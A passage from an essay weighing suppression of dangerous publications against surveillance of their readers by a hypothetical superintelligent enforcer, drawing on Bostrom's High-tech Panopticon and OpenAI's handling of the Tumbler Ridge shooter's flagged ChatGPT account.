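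The announcement created an attention hazard, since attackers now know there is something to find. But it also gave defenders more reason to hurry. The publisher of the alarm plans could likewise tell customers that a bank's system is weak and show the proof only to the bank.

The discovery also illustrates Bostrom's doubts about censorship. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may find them too. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

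Delay cannot protect everything either. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a strategy called "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", in which intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they hope to read in future. New encryption will protect new messages, but those an adversary has already copied will stay secret only until the adversary finds a way to read them.

### Watching readers or silencing a publisher

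If the enforcer leaves the publisher alone, it may have to watch her readers. Watching a million readers to avoid restricting one publisher is more defensible than it first appears, because suppression would also deprive the honest readers of the work.

Surveillance reaches much further into each reader's life. Recording who had opened the paper would not be enough, because someone could prepare an attack in a kitchen or a rented garage. In an extreme version that Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output.

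Bostrom reaches no overall judgment on whether such a system would be worth having. It could help a despotic government protect itself from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who believed everything they said was on record might become more cautious and conventional. They might also avoid reading anything that could make them look dangerous, so surveillance could deter many of the readers it was meant to leave free.

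Whether suppressing dangerous publications restricts liberty less than watching everybody depends partly on how many there are. If the enforcer would suppress one paper in a decade, silencing one scientist is probably a smaller loss of liberty than watching everybody for ten years. If it would suppress thousands, surveillance could be the smaller loss, since one system could guard against the misuse of them all.

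An enforcer that forecasts what individual readers will do has probably already done much of the watching needed to stop misuse after publication. It cannot present suppression as a way to spare readers' privacy, because it invaded their privacy to make the forecasts. An enforcer with only an aggregate forecast could honestly make that argument, since without suppression it would have to start watching people it had so far left alone.

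The superintelligence could also monitor materials instead of readers. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own synthesis machines. This would burden researchers who order DNA but not people who only read about it. If the scientist's method requires an unusual ingredient, monitoring its sale may prevent most attacks without keeping a list of readers.

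Neyman suggests reducing the risk of abuse by having one system decide what is necessary to keep the peace, another check that the decision falls within the night watchman's remit, and a third carry it out. The enforcer would still learn about readers, but this division might stop it from using that information for other purposes.

### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

Watching people is of little use unless the watcher knows how to respond. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

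OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, says the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated calling the police.

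OpenAI did not call the police because its policy required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) reports that the company had found no credible or imminent planning. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued against reporting people too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

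The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Readers whom the enforcer refused could similarly get the scientist's method under another name or from a friend.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would report the original account if the company found it today. According to The Next Web (2026), the revised policy no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer a conversation to the police. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers a later magazine article about the chats. That article does not describe its sources, so it is a poor basis for judging what OpenAI's staff should have concluded.

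The case looks clearer in hindsight than it could have in June 2025. OpenAI had grounds to suspect one user, which is far short of a reliable forecast. It also has hundreds of millions of users, and a system that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would send the police to 1,000 innocent people for every 100 million users. A call to the police might not have prevented the attack either, since they had already visited the attacker's home several times over concerns about mental health.

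In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues for more transparency from AI companies and against relying on more reports to the police. He also describes how the minister summoned OpenAI's executives to explain why they had not alerted the police about this user. The complaint was about how the company had dealt with one dangerous person, not its decision to offer the chatbot to everyone else. People who reason the same way about the scientist would expect an enforcer that knows the killer's name to act against the killer.

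### The bank and the laboratory

A short delay would be enough for the alarm plans, provided the banks receive advance copies. The delay should end on a fixed date, because otherwise a bank could block publication indefinitely by doing nothing. If the enforcer knows who the burglars are, the publisher does not need to wait at all. If it does not know, the threat of punishment will still deter many of them, because burglars usually hope to be free to spend the money.

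Redaction works less well for the alarm plans because the customers use the details as evidence. Suppression would harm the publisher and her readers more than any other measure, and the loss it would prevent is one the bank can recover or insure against.

In the scientist's case, the right measure depends on what the enforcer knows. It can intercept a terrorist who has begun to prepare, and it has years to help the contented student. If it knows only that a few unidentified readers are dangerous, it could ask the scientist to give the method only to approved laboratories while other researchers work on a defence. Many scientists would probably agree. If she refused, the enforcer could compel her only under the principle about catastrophes, and it would have to set dates for reviewing the restriction, because an indefinite delay would be suppression.

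The case for suppression is strongest when the attack would be catastrophic, no defence is in sight, misusers could act too quickly to be stopped by an enforcer that cannot identify them, and nobody else is likely to discover the method soon. These conditions will not often occur together, since a method simple enough for many people to use may also be simple enough for many people to find. But a recipe may be easy to follow even if it took a brilliant scientist twenty years to find, and in that case her silence might protect people for a long time.
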